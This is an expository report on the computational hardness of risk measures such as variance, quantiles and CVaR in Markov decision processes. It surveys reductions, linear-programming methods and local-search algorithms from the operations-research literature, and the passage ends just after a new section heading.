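# The Computational Hardness of Verifying Tail Risk in Markov Decision Processes

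## Policies, total cost and the measures of risk

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a task that unfolds in steps. At each step someone chooses an action, which has a cost, and what happens next depends partly on chance. Operations researchers, economists and computer scientists use MDPs to plan routes, inventories, investments and the behaviour of machines. The total cost of a run is the sum of the costs of its steps. This total is random, so the same way of acting can lead to a low total in one run and a very high one in another.

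Computers can find the average of this total quickly, even for large models. But even when the model is fully known, it can take an infeasible amount of computation to determine exactly whether the total stays under a budget with probability 99%, or how large it is on average in the worst 1% of runs. These questions matter most for tasks that happen only once, because bad luck can't average out over many repetitions. Meggendorfer (2022), in *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path*, gives the examples of a retirement savings plan and the route of a Mars rover.

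### From a model to a random total

An MDP has a finite set of states, including a starting state, and a finite set of actions. For each state s and action a, the model specifies a cost c(s, a) and, for every state s′, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. Costs are non-negative integers unless stated otherwise. Fractional costs can be converted to integers by multiplying all costs by a common denominator. One or more states are goals, where the run ends. Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, describe a research project this way. In each state, the investigators can hire a programmer, travel to collaborators or buy equipment. Every choice costs money, and the next state is uncertain.

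A policy is a rule that picks the next action. The simplest policies are memoryless, meaning the action depends only on the current state, so a table with one action per state describes the whole policy. In general, a policy may use everything that has happened so far and may choose actions at random.

Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state by chance alone. Under a memoryless policy π, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, π(s)). A policy with memory also produces a Markov chain, but each state of that chain combines an original state with the contents of the memory, so a policy with a large memory produces a large chain.

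The total cost is the sum of all step costs until the run reaches a goal, and it is finite only if the run reaches one. In *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis call a memoryless policy "proper" if it reaches the goal with probability one from every starting state. Most results about total cost need some assumption of this kind.

### Why the average is easy

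Write v(s) for the expected cost still to come when the run is in state s, under a fixed memoryless policy π. The cost to come is the cost of the next step plus the cost after it, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, whether or not the parts are independent. So

v(s) = c(s, π(s)) + Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · v(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′, and v is 0 at the goal. There is one such equation for each state. They are linear, and for a proper policy they have exactly one solution, which ordinary elimination finds in a number of arithmetic steps that grows with the cube of the number of states.

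When each attempt in a single state costs 3 and succeeds with probability 1/4, and attempts repeat until one succeeds, the total cost can be any positive multiple of 3, so it has no upper bound. Its average v satisfies v = 3 + (3/4)v, which gives v = 12.

Choosing the best policy is barely harder. Suppose the run arrives in state s with a running total of r, the cost it has accumulated so far. If the planner takes action a and acts as well as possible afterwards, the expected total is r plus the cost of a plus the average of the values at the next states. The amount r appears in this sum for every action, so it cannot change which action is best. The planner may forget it. What remains is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

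v*(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v*(s′) ].

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis prove that the optimal values are the only solution of this equation, and that some memoryless policy attains them, when at least one proper policy exists and every improper policy has infinite expected cost from some state.

Linear programming, which maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, finds the solution. The variables are the values v(s), with v = 0 at the goal. The constraints require v(s) ≤ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) for every state and every action, and the expression to maximise is the sum of all v(s). Each constraint limits v(s) to what action a could achieve, and maximising the sum raises every value to the lowest of its limits. With 100 states and two actions in each, there are 2^100 memoryless policies, about 10^30, but the linear program has only 100 variables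 and 200 constraints. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, give this program for discounted costs, where later steps count for less, and note that under reasonable assumptions the undiscounted problem is computationally equivalent. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so the best expected cost can be computed in polynomial time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the problem is also among the hardest of those solvable in polynomial time, so it is probably hard to split among many processors working in parallel.

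The dual of this program shows more clearly what the average leaves out. Its variables are flows, which measure roughly how often, on average, the run takes action a in state s. The expected total is the sum of each flow times its cost. But flows do not record which costs fall in the same run. For example, a traveller might face two tolls of 1 and pay each half the time. The total is 0 or 2 if the traveller always pays both or neither, and 1 every time if the traveller always pays exactly one. Both cases have the same flows and the same average, but only the first carries a risk of paying 2.

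### Variance, threshold probability, quantile and CVaR

Meggendorfer uses a small distribution that serves well for comparing measures of risk. Suppose some policy leads to the following total costs.

| Total cost | Probability | Probability of a higher cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 80% |
| 5 | 35% | 45% |
| 7 | 25% | 20% |
| 8 | 5% | 15% |
| 9 | 15% | 0% |

The mean is 0.20·2 + 0.35·5 + 0.25·7 + 0.05·8 + 0.15·9 = 5.65.

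The variance is the expected squared distance from the mean, which equals the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Here that is 37.15 − 31.9225 = 5.2275, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 2.29. A cost below the mean adds as much to the variance as an equally likely cost the same distance above it. In this example the lowest possible cost, 2, contributes 0.20·(5.65 − 2)² ≈ 2.66, more than half of the variance. A planner who minimises variance may therefore have a reason to add unnecessary costs when the early costs happen to be low.

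A threshold probability is the probability that the total cost stays within a given budget, or that it exceeds the budget. For a budget of 7, these probabilities are 80% and 20%, respectively.

A quantile is the smallest budget that suffices with at least a given probability. In finance it is usually called value-at-risk (VaR). Here it is labeled by the fraction t of bad outcomes, so the VaR at level t is the smallest v for which the probability of a cost above v is at most t. At the 40% level, a budget of 5 is too small because 45% of outcomes exceed it. Only 20% exceed 7, so the VaR is 7. Some authors would label this value by 60% instead, because 7 is also the smallest budget that suffices with at least that probability. The VaR of a discrete distribution can jump at a boundary level. At 45% it drops to 5, because the probability of exceeding 5 is exactly 45%.

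Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, is the average total cost over the worst fraction t of outcomes. To find it at the 40% level, start from the top of the table. The cost of 9 supplies 15 percentage points and the cost of 8 supplies 5, which leaves 20 to come from the 25 points at cost 7. The average is

(0.15·9 + 0.05·8 + 0.20·7) / 0.40 = 3.15 / 0.40 = 7.875.

In general, if v is the VaR at level t, the CVaR is the sum of x·P(x) over all costs x above v, plus (t − P(cost > v))·v, all divided by t. At t = 100% the CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as t shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst possible cost.

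The definition fails unless the 25 points at cost 7 are split. A common formula for continuous distributions adds up all costs at or beyond the VaR, weighted by probability, and divides by t. For the table at the 25% level, where the VaR is again 7, this gives 3.5 / 0.25 = 14, although the correct value is 8.4 and no outcome costs more than 9. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with payoffs in which the unsplit formula moves in the wrong direction as the fraction grows. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, had already warned that most definitions of expected shortfall agree for continuous losses but may differ when the distribution has jumps. Rockafellar and Uryasev worked out the theory for distributions with jumps in *Conditional value-at-risk for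 general loss distributions*. The total cost in an MDP with integer costs always has jumps, so the split definition is the one to use. It also removes the boundary problem, since at 45% the CVaR is about 7.78 whether one takes the VaR to be 5 or 7.

VaR and CVaR can differ greatly for the same policy. If the cost of 9 in the table becomes 900 and nothing else changes, the VaR at 40% is still 7, but the CVaR rises to 342.

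### The expanded state space

None of these measures satisfies the Bellman equation in its standard form. Suppose a fair coin flip leads either to a state where the remaining cost is certain to be 0 or to one where it is certain to be 10. The average of the two expected costs is 5, which is the correct expected total. The average of the two variances is 0, but the variance of the total is 25. At the 40% level, the CVaRs of the two states are 0 and 10, which average to 5, but the CVaR of the total is 10 because the worst 40% of outcomes all pass through the second state.

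Threshold probabilities raise a different difficulty, because the best action can depend on the cost already incurred. Suppose a run reaches a fork with a running total of either 1 or 7, each with probability one half, and the budget is 10. The safe action costs 5. The gamble costs 2 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3. Both actions lead to the goal. With a running total of 1, the safe action always stays within the budget, while the gamble does so with probability 0.7. With a running total of 7, the safe action always exceeds the budget, while the gamble still stays within it with probability 0.7. A policy that uses the running total can therefore stay within the budget with probability 0.85. A policy that uses only the state reaches 0.7 if it always gambles and 0.5 if it always plays safe. For minimizing expected cost, the gamble is better at either running total (4.4 against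 5).

The standard remedy is to include the running total in the state, so that each new state is a pair (s, r) of an original state s and a possible running total r. Taking action a in (s, r) leads to (s′, r + c(s, a)) with the original probability P(s′ | s, a). *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) uses the same construction with rewards in place of costs. In the larger model, staying within a budget B means reaching a goal paired with some r ≤ B. The probability of this event is the expectation of a variable that is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, so the Bellman equation and linear programming apply again. All running totals above B can share one "over budget" state, because costs never decrease the total and a run that exceeds B therefore stays above it.

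The method works, but the expanded space can be very large. With N original states, it has up to N·(B + 1) states besides the over-budget one. Thirty binary digits are enough to write a budget above one billion, and each further digit doubles the range of the budget and with it the expanded space. The growth is therefore exponential in the length of the input, as Haase and Kiefer point out. An algorithm runs in pseudo-polynomial time if its running time is polynomial in the values of the input numbers rather than in their length in digits. Such an algorithm is practical when costs are small integers, such as hours or steps, but not when they are twelve-figure amounts in cents.

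Even when totals are capped at the budget, a small model can produce an enormous number of different totals. For example, an MDP with about sixty states can describe thirty coin tosses in which heads costs 1 on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and so on, doubling each time, while tails costs nothing. The total can take 2^30 different values, more than a billion.

But a large expanded space does not prove that a problem is hard. In the coin example, every total from 0 to 2^30 − 1 is equally likely, so the probability of staying within any budget B in that range is (B + 1)/2^30, which a computer can calculate without listing the totals. Every model might have a similar shortcut, and we need complexity theory to rule that out.

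### SUBSET SUM and the complexity classes

Complexity theorists classify yes-or-no problems by how the computation needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. Considering only yes-or-no problems loses little, because anyone who can decide whether a value lies below a given number can approximate the value by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in time polynomial in the length of the input. NP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One example is SUBSET SUM, which asks whether some selection from a list of integers adds up to a given target. For the list 4, 7, 12, 21 and the target 25, the answer is yes, with the selection 4 and 21 as the certificate. For the target 24 the answer is no, which can be confirmed by trying all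 sixteen selections. A list of a hundred numbers has 2^100 selections, and no known method is always fast. Some authors, including Mannor and Tsitsiklis, use the name SUBSET SUM for the special case in which the target is half the sum of the list, where the task is to split the numbers into two groups with equal sums.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is NP-complete, and other classes have "hard" and "complete" problems in the same sense. SUBSET SUM is NP-complete, so we can prove that a risk problem is NP-hard by translating any instance of SUBSET SUM, in polynomial time, into an instance of the risk problem with the same answer. Nearly all experts believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are different, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

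This report also uses three larger classes, PP, PSPACE and EXPTIME. PP contains the problems for which some randomised polynomial-time machine accepts with probability at least one half exactly when the answer is yes. Running the machine a feasible number of times and counting how often it accepts does not reliably settle such a problem, because the acceptance probability may differ from one half by an exponentially small amount. PP contains NP, and Haase and Kiefer cite a theorem of Toda by which every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes extending NP, could be solved in polynomial time if PP problems could be answered in a single step. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. EXPTIME contains those solvable in time exponential in a polynomial of the input length.

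Each of the classes P, NP, PP, PSPACE and EXPTIME contains the one before it. P is known to be smaller than EXPTIME, but no one has proved which of these containments are strict. An EXPTIME-complete problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas hardness for NP, PP or PSPACE rules one out only if that class is larger than P.

Tail questions about total cost are computationally hard, sometimes even when only one policy is possible. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026) proves that evaluating a quantile exactly for a fixed policy is PP-hard in models with just two states and one action.

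How hard a problem is can also depend on the size of its numbers. SUBSET SUM has a simple pseudo-polynomial algorithm, which goes through the list one number at a time and keeps a table of all sums up to the target that the numbers so far can produce. A sum j is available after the next number k if it was available before, or if j − k was. With n numbers and target T, the table has about n·T entries, which is little work when T is a thousand and far too much when T has forty digits. The running sums in this table correspond to the running totals in the expanded state space.

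A problem is strongly NP-hard if it stays NP-hard even when all the numbers in the input are small. The standard starting point for proving this is 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "this or that or the other". Its difficulty comes from the logic, and it has no large numbers for an algorithm to exploit. Unless P equals NP, a strongly NP-hard problem has no pseudo-polynomial algorithm either. Rounding the costs to coarser units may make a weakly NP-hard risk problem manageable, but it does not remove the difficulty of a strongly NP-hard one.

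### One policy, some policy, all policies

A bound such as "the total stays within 100 with probability at least 85%" leads to three different problems, and much confusion about hardness comes from mixing them up.

The task here is to check whether a given policy for the MDP meets the bound. In the research project, the investigators have planned all their activities, and only the outcomes are uncertain. Because the policy is fixed, the object to analyse is a Markov chain.

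In the problem of choosing among policies, the investigators have not yet decided what to do and want to know whether any policy is safe enough to meet the bound. The candidates include far more than the memoryless policies, because a good policy may need to depend on the running total.

The problem of whether all policies meet the bound arises when somebody else makes the choices, or nobody in particular does. Ummels and Baier (2013), in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*, give the example of several processes that compete for access to a shared resource. An engineer wants the smallest time *t* such that a process waits at most *t* with probability above 90%, regardless of the order in which the system serves the processes.

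The last two problems are linked by negation. All policies stay within the budget with probability at least 85% exactly when no policy stays within it with probability below 85%. An algorithm that searches for a violating policy therefore also answers the question about all policies, with yes and no swapped. Ummels and Baier use this to treat quantile problems in pairs, since a problem about all policies and its negated counterpart about some policy lead to the same number. Swapping the answers doesn't affect membership in P, PP, PSPACE or EXPTIME, but it can affect membership in NP, because a problem with short certificates for "yes" need not have them for "no". The search for a violation looks for the policy with the lowest probability of staying within the budget, whereas a cautious planner wants the one with the highest.

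All three problems are easy for expected cost. Linear equations give the value of one policy, and a linear program gives the lowest value that any policy can achieve. If every policy is sure to reach the goal, a second linear program with the inequalities reversed gives the highest value.

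## Variance constraints

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz proposed judging an investment portfolio by the mean and variance of its return. Mannor and Tsitsiklis apply the same trade-off to MDPs. They ask whether, given a model and two numbers λ and v, some policy achieves a mean total reward of at least λ with a variance of at most v. Rewards may be positive or negative, and each run lasts a fixed number of steps T. Turning rewards into costs changes the sign of the mean but not the variance, so their results also hold for costs.

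Checking one given policy against both limits takes polynomial time. Finding a policy that meets them is NP-hard.

### Two easy cases

Fix a memoryless policy π. Let m(s) be the expected cost still to come from state s, and σ²(s) the variance of that cost. One step costs c(s, π(s)) and leads to some state s′, so the forecast of the total changes from m(s) to c(s, π(s)) + m(s′). The difference is the surprise in that step. Surprises in different steps are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

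σ²(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · [ (c(s, π(s)) + m(s′) − m(s))² + σ²(s′) ],

with σ² = 0 at the goal. Once the values m(s) are known, these equations are linear in σ², and elimination solves them. Take again the task in which each attempt costs 3 and succeeds with probability 1/4, so that the mean is 12. A success changes the forecast from 12 to 3 and a failure changes it from 12 to 15. The variance therefore satisfies σ² = (1/4)·81 + (3/4)·(9 + σ²), which gives 108.

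Matthew Sobel published formulas of this kind for discounted rewards in 1982. *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Xia, 2017) derives the variance in the discounted case as an expected discounted total. If the original discount factor is β, this total has discount factor β² and a new step reward that depends on the means.

That dependence on the means makes the variance hard to optimise. In the Bellman equation for the average, the planner compares actions in one state while the values of later states stay fixed. In the equation for the variance, changing the action in a later state also changes the forecasts m, and therefore the surprises in all earlier steps. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note that Sobel's expressions are quadratic in the transition probabilities and do not lead to convex optimisation problems.

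The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the planner considers only policies with the best possible mean. In *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*, Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022) show how to find the one with the least variance. They first compute the best mean m(s) from every state s by linear programming, then delete every action that does not attain the optimum in the Bellman equation. Every remaining policy has mean m(s) from each state s. The squared surprise is then a fixed number for each transition, so it acts as an ordinary step cost, and minimising the variance means minimising an expected total. A memoryless policy achieves this minimum. If the planner in the example could replace the repeated attempts with a single payment of 12, both options would have the best mean, and the procedure would choose the payment because its variance is 0 rather than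 108.

Xia extends this to prescribed means for discounted rewards, with a mean set for every state that need not be the best one. The deterministic memoryless policies that achieve all these means are exactly those that pick, separately in each state, an action from a certain list, so the same method works. But a planner normally cares only about the mean from the starting state, and many different prescriptions for the other states could produce it. A planner who would accept a mean 1% below the best in return for a much smaller variance still has to search among those prescriptions.

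### What a policy may depend on

To minimize expected cost, it is enough to consider policies that fix one action for each state. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show with three small examples that this is no longer enough under a variance constraint.

Suppose there is one decision and two actions. Action a yields a reward with mean 0 and variance 0, and action b yields one with mean 1 and variance 1. The variance must not exceed 1/2, so a deterministic policy has to choose a and gets a mean of 0. A randomized policy that takes b with probability p has mean p and variance 2p − p². With p = 1/4, the mean is 1/4 and the variance is 7/16, which is allowed. The highest mean within the limit is about 0.29, reached when p is about 0.29.

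Knowing the running total can help even more. Suppose a policy can either stop at the start with a total reward of 0 or continue. If it continues, the first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the policy then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the variance must be 0, a policy that depends only on time and state has to stop at the start, because it can't use the second reward to offset the first. A policy that uses the running total can choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so its total is always 1.

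In the third example, the process passes through one of two states before the decision. The states do not affect rewards, but a deterministic policy that remembers which one occurred can use it as a coin toss and get the same benefit as randomising. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that a policy that can randomise directly gains nothing from remembering more than the time, the current state and the total reward so far.

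### A perfect split

The hardness proof starts from the form of SUBSET SUM in which the task is to divide a list of positive integers r₁, …, rₙ into two groups with equal sums. Mannor and Tsitsiklis turn the list into an MDP whose only random event is a fair coin flip, after which the run either ends at once with a total of 0 or passes through n states in a row. In the i-th state, the policy chooses a reward of either rᵢ or −rᵢ. λ is set so low that every policy meets the requirement on the mean, so the problem is whether some policy has variance 0.

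Half of all runs end with a total of 0. The variance is 0 only if every run has the same total, so the other runs must also end with 0. This happens exactly when the numbers taken with a plus sign have the same sum as those taken with a minus sign. Every policy with variance 0 therefore gives a perfect split of the list, and every perfect split gives such a policy.

For the list 3, 5, 8, the policy that takes +3, +5 and −8 has variance 0. For the list 3, 5, 7, every choice of signs gives an odd sum (±1, ±5, ±9 or ±15), so no policy has variance 0. The best choice is 3 + 5 − 7 = 1, which makes the total 0 or 1 with equal probability and gives a variance of 1/4.

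Randomising between choices of signs can't bring the variance below 1/4. If X is the total on the long branch, the variance over all runs is E[X²]/2 − (E[X])²/4. Since (E[X])² is at most E[X²], this variance is at least E[X²]/4, and X² is at least 1 because X is an odd integer. The same argument applies to any list without a perfect split. The least variance in these models is therefore either 0 or at least 1/4, so even an estimate accurate to within 0.1 would solve SUBSET SUM.

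The coin toss is the only randomness in this model, and anybody can check a proposed list of signs by adding up the signed numbers, so the difficulty lies entirely in choosing the signs. The negative rewards are not essential. Adding rᵢ to both rewards in the i-th state, and the sum of all the rᵢ to the short branch, makes every reward non-negative and raises every total by the same constant, which leaves the variance unchanged. The proof does need large numbers, because SUBSET SUM is easy when the integers are small.

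### Hardness with small numbers

If the policy may depend only on time and state, the problem remains hard even when the numbers are small. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove strong NP-hardness for this class of policies by a reduction from 3SAT in which every reward is 0, 1 or −1.

The construction starts from a 3SAT instance with k clauses. The first step leads, with equal probability, either to an end state with a total reward of 0 or to one of k states, one for each clause. In the state for "x₂ or not x₄ or x₅", the policy picks the literal that is supposed to make the clause true. Picking x₂ or x₅ gives a reward of 1, and picking "not x₄" gives −1. The run then moves to a state for the chosen variable, where the policy chooses a reward of 1 or −1 and the run ends.

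Some runs end with 0, so variance 0 again requires that all of them do, which means the second reward must cancel the first. A choice of −1 in the state of a variable stands for "true" and a choice of 1 for "false". A run that uses a plain variable earns 1 first and must then earn −1, so the variable has to be true. Likewise, a negated variable has to be false. Since the policy depends only on time and state, it makes the same choice in the state of x₂ whichever condition the run came from. If one condition relies on x₂ and another on "not x₂", one of the two runs therefore ends with 2 or −2. So variance 0 is possible exactly when a single truth assignment satisfies all the conditions.

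The construction does not work against a policy that uses the running total, because such a policy can see whether the total is 1 or −1 and choose the opposite, whether or not the conditions are satisfiable. The best of the simpler policies therefore performs worse and is also harder to find. Mannor and Tsitsiklis conclude that there is no reason to consider the simpler classes further, and design their algorithms for policies that may randomise and use the running total.

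### Linear programs for a fixed mean

Suppose all rewards are integers between −K and K. The running total then lies between −KT and KT, so a model with N states has at most N·(2KT + 1) expanded states. The variables of the linear program are again flows, also called state-action frequencies. Here each flow is the probability of taking a given action in a given expanded state at a given time. Linear equations set the probability of being in an expanded state equal to the probability that flows into it from the previous step. Any solution of these equations corresponds to a randomised policy.

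Let z(s, w) be the probability that the run ends in state s with total w. The mean and the second moment, which is the expected square of the total, are both linear in these numbers:

mean = Σ w · z(s, w), second moment = Σ w² · z(s, w).

The variance is the second moment minus the square of the mean. If the planner fixes the mean at exactly λ, then λ² is a constant, and "variance at most v" becomes the linear inequality "second moment at most v + λ²". Linear programming can therefore decide in pseudo-polynomial time whether a policy with mean λ and variance at most v exists. No polynomial-time algorithm can do this unless P equals NP, because the SUBSET SUM construction with mean 0 and variance 0 is a special case.

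The original problem asks for a mean of *at least* λ. The mean is then a variable, and its square enters the constraint. This destroys the convexity on which linear programming depends. Consider two actions, one with a certain reward of 0 and one with a certain reward of 2. Both have variance 0. A policy that tosses a fair coin between them has mean 1, but its variance is 1. The pairs (0, 0) and (2, 0) of mean and variance are achievable and the point halfway between them is not. Piribauer and colleagues give the general formula. If a policy follows one policy with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, and these have means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², then the variance of the mixture is

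p·σ₁² + (1 − p)·σ₂² + p(1 − p)·(μ₁ − μ₂)².

The last term is the variance added by not knowing which of the two policies the run will follow. As p changes, the pairs of mean and variance trace an arc of a parabola that bulges towards higher variance. The pairs of mean and second moment, by contrast, fill a convex polygon. The minimum variance over this polygon always occurs at a corner, but the polygon may have very many corners, and Mannor and Tsitsiklis found no pseudo-polynomial algorithm to find that corner.

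They could settle only the case v = 0 for integer rewards. A policy with variance 0 guarantees a particular total, so the algorithm can try every integer between −KT and KT. For each, it works backwards from the end, marking the expanded states from which the policy can guarantee that total under every outcome with positive probability. Finding the *largest* variance is also tractable, since it means maximising a concave function over the polygon, which takes pseudo-polynomial time. The policy that attains it usually randomises, as the coin toss between 0 and 2 does.

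In 2011, it was still unknown whether a pseudo-polynomial algorithm exists for a general limit v, even with no requirement on the mean, and no later work appears to have settled the question. Piribauer and colleagues list the problem with limits on both the mean and the variance as a direction for future research. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Yu, 2025) still describes solving finite-horizon mean-variance problems effectively as an open problem, and offers a partial answer.

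What Mannor and Tsitsiklis do provide is an approximate trade-off curve. Write v*(λ) for the least variance of any policy with mean at least λ. Their algorithm divides the range of possible means into short intervals. In each interval a linear program finds the smallest second moment, and subtracting the larger of the squares that matter, that of the interval's upper end, gives a slight underestimate of the least variance there. The estimate v̂(λ) is the lowest of these values over the interval that contains λ and all intervals above it. It satisfies

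v*(λ − ν) − ε ≤ v̂(λ) ≤ v*(λ + ν) + ε

for any tolerances ε and ν that the user chooses, in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, T, K, 1/ε and 1/ν. Rounding extends the method to rewards that are not integers.

The guarantee allows errors in both the mean and the variance. Where the least variance rises steeply with the required mean, the error in the variance can be large even when ν is small. Mannor and Tsitsiklis say they do not know how to efficiently compute a value within ε of v*(λ) itself.

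### Variance as a penalty

A planner can penalise variance instead of limiting it. The variance-penalised expectation of a policy is its mean minus κ times its variance, where κ > 0 measures how much the planner dislikes variance. Investors often use this form because it has only one parameter.

A penalty is not a substitute for a limit. Suppose three actions are available for a single decision, with these means and variances:

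| Action | Mean | Variance | Mean − κ · variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | 1 − 0.9κ |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 − κ |

If the variance must not exceed 0.9, B is the best choice, even when the planner may randomise. But no value of κ selects B, because B beats C only when κ is above 10 and beats A only when κ is below about 1.1. Varying the penalty finds only policies whose pairs lie on the boundary of the convex hull of all achievable pairs. Since the achievable pairs do not form a convex set, this method can miss the best policy under a variance limit.

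With the penalty, a deterministic policy is always optimal, although it may still need the running total. By the formula for mixtures, randomising between two policies never gives less variance than the average of their variances, so the mixture's penalised value is never higher than that of the better policy.

Piribauer and colleagues show that deciding whether some policy reaches a given penalised value is EXPTIME-hard when rewards are non-negative and runs continue until they reach a goal, without a fixed number of steps. The proof builds on a result of Haase and Kiefer about hitting an exact total with certainty, and uses the same device as the SUBSET SUM construction. With probability one half the run goes straight to the goal with the target total, and otherwise it enters the original model. When κ is large enough, only a policy with zero variance can reach the required value, and such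 a policy must always hit the target. The result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm even if P equals NP.

The construction of Piribauer and colleagues also gives PSPACE-hardness for models without cycles, where every run is short. The finite-horizon problem of deciding whether a policy with variance 0 exists is therefore PSPACE-hard, so it is in NP only if NP equals PSPACE. Mannor and Tsitsiklis remark that this problem is NP-complete, but their proof shows only NP-hardness. A policy with variance 0 may have to react differently to exponentially many running totals, so it may be too large to serve as a short certificate.

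In the other direction, Piribauer and colleagues show that the decision problem belongs to NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates of exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time. Without a fixed horizon, the running total can grow forever, so the expanded state space is infinite. They cut it off at a saturation point, beyond which every optimal policy minimises the expected remaining reward. This point is computable in polynomial time and hence at most exponentially large. Among the policies that minimise the expected remaining reward, the one with the least variance is optimal, and the polynomial-time method for expectation-optimal policies finds it. An algorithm can then guess and evaluate the exponentially large table of actions for running totals below the saturation point.

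It is unknown whether the guessing is necessary. For some related objectives, a saturation point leads to an exponentially large system of linear inequalities, solvable in exponential time. For the penalised variance, the inequalities are quadratic, and Piribauer and colleagues leave open whether they have enough special structure to be solved in exponential time too.

### A search that climbs to a local optimum

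The algorithm of Xia and Yu addresses the penalised problem over a finite horizon. It rests on the fact that the variance of a random total R is the smallest value of E[(R − y)²] over all numbers y, and that the smallest value occurs when y is the mean. The best penalised value is therefore the maximum, over all policies and all y, of

E[ R − κ·(R − y)² ].

For a fixed y, this is the expected value of a quantity that depends only on the final total. Adding the running total to the state turns the problem into an ordinary MDP, which backward recursion solves. The algorithm starts from some policy and sets y to the mean total under that policy. It then finds the best policy for this y, updates y to the new policy's mean total, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes.

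Xia and Yu prove that the penalised value rises at every step and that the search stops after finitely many steps at a local optimum. There, neither a small change in y nor mixing in a little of another policy improves the value, apart from policies with the same mean and variance. The search can still miss a better policy elsewhere, as actions A and C from the table show. Let κ = 1, so that A has the value 0 and C has the value 1. Starting from A, the algorithm sets y = 0. A then scores 0 and C scores 2 − (1 + 4) = −3, because its reward lies far from 0. The algorithm keeps A and stops, but it would have kept C if it had started there.

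The search is guaranteed to find the global optimum if the states and actions form convex sets of real numbers, the action sets are compact, and the next state and reward are both linear in the current state and action. Portfolio selection meets these conditions. Xia and Yu tested the algorithm on a problem with three risky securities, one riskless security and four periods, and it reached the known solution from all five starting values, which were between 2 and 20. In an inventory problem it found only local optima. The hardness proofs concern MDPs with finitely many states and actions, which do not meet the conditions. For these MDPs, the algorithm must also work through the expanded state space at every step, so its practical speed depends on the range of totals as well as the number of rounds.

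*Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) addresses a related problem, optimizing the mean and variance of rewards in the long-run steady state rather than of the total reward of a run. It uses a similar auxiliary number y and reaches the global optimum in finitely many iterations.

### When good luck counts as risk

A variance constraint may not be worth the computational effort, because variance penalizes unexpectedly good results. Mannor and Tsitsiklis acknowledge that a decision maker with large early gains may deliberately seek losses later to keep the variance small.

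Suppose an investor has earned 20 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise, and may throw away 10 before the end. If the investor keeps everything, the mean is 11 and the variance is 9. If the investor discards the extra 10 whenever it appears, the total is always 10. With κ = 1, the first policy scores 2 and the second scores 10. In the expression that Xia and Yu maximise, R − κ·(R − y)² increases with R only up to y + 1/(2κ) for a fixed y. At the optimum, y is the mean, so any further gain lowers the score once the total exceeds the mean by 1/(2κ).

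This is also why optimal policies beyond the saturation point minimise the reward they collect from then on. Piribauer and colleagues give an example in which a run reaches its final decision with a total of n with probability (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The policy can then take one more unit or decline it without penalty. With κ = 1, a policy that always takes the unit scores 0. Taking it only when the total is 0 scores 1/4, and taking it when the total is 0 or 1 scores 9/16. Also taking it when the total is 2 lowers the score to 33/64. The best of these policies therefore declines the extra unit in a quarter of all runs, although always accepting it would leave the investor at least as well off in every run.

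When the total is a cost, the late behaviour is more sensible. Piribauer and colleagues note that their results carry over to minimising both the expected cost and the variance. In that setting, the optimal policy still minimises the expected remaining cost once the running total is high. The perverse incentive instead arises in runs whose cost so far is low.

In some applications, consistency is the aim. Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe a manufacturing process that deposits material on a surface, where the engineer wants a large amount on average but also wants all components to be alike. A component with far too much material is then as unwelcome as one with far too little. Variance penalties also have a classical justification in finance. Piribauer and colleagues note that if returns are normally distributed and the investor's utility is exponential, maximising expected utility is equivalent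 to maximising the variance-penalised expectation. However, the total cost in a small MDP can be far from normal, as in the example of the investor with the occasional windfall.

Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, consider other penalties for this reason. One is the semi-variance, which counts only outcomes below the mean. In the windfall example, keeping everything raises the mean to 11, so the ordinary result of 10 counts as a shortfall and the semi-variance is 0.9·(11 − 10)² = 0.9. With κ = 1 the score is 10.1, so the investor now prefers to keep the money. With κ = 2 the score falls to 9.2, and throwing the windfall away is better again.

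## Checking one fixed policy against a cost budget

Checking a given policy against a cost budget is hard, whereas under a variance limit the check is easy and only finding a policy is hard.

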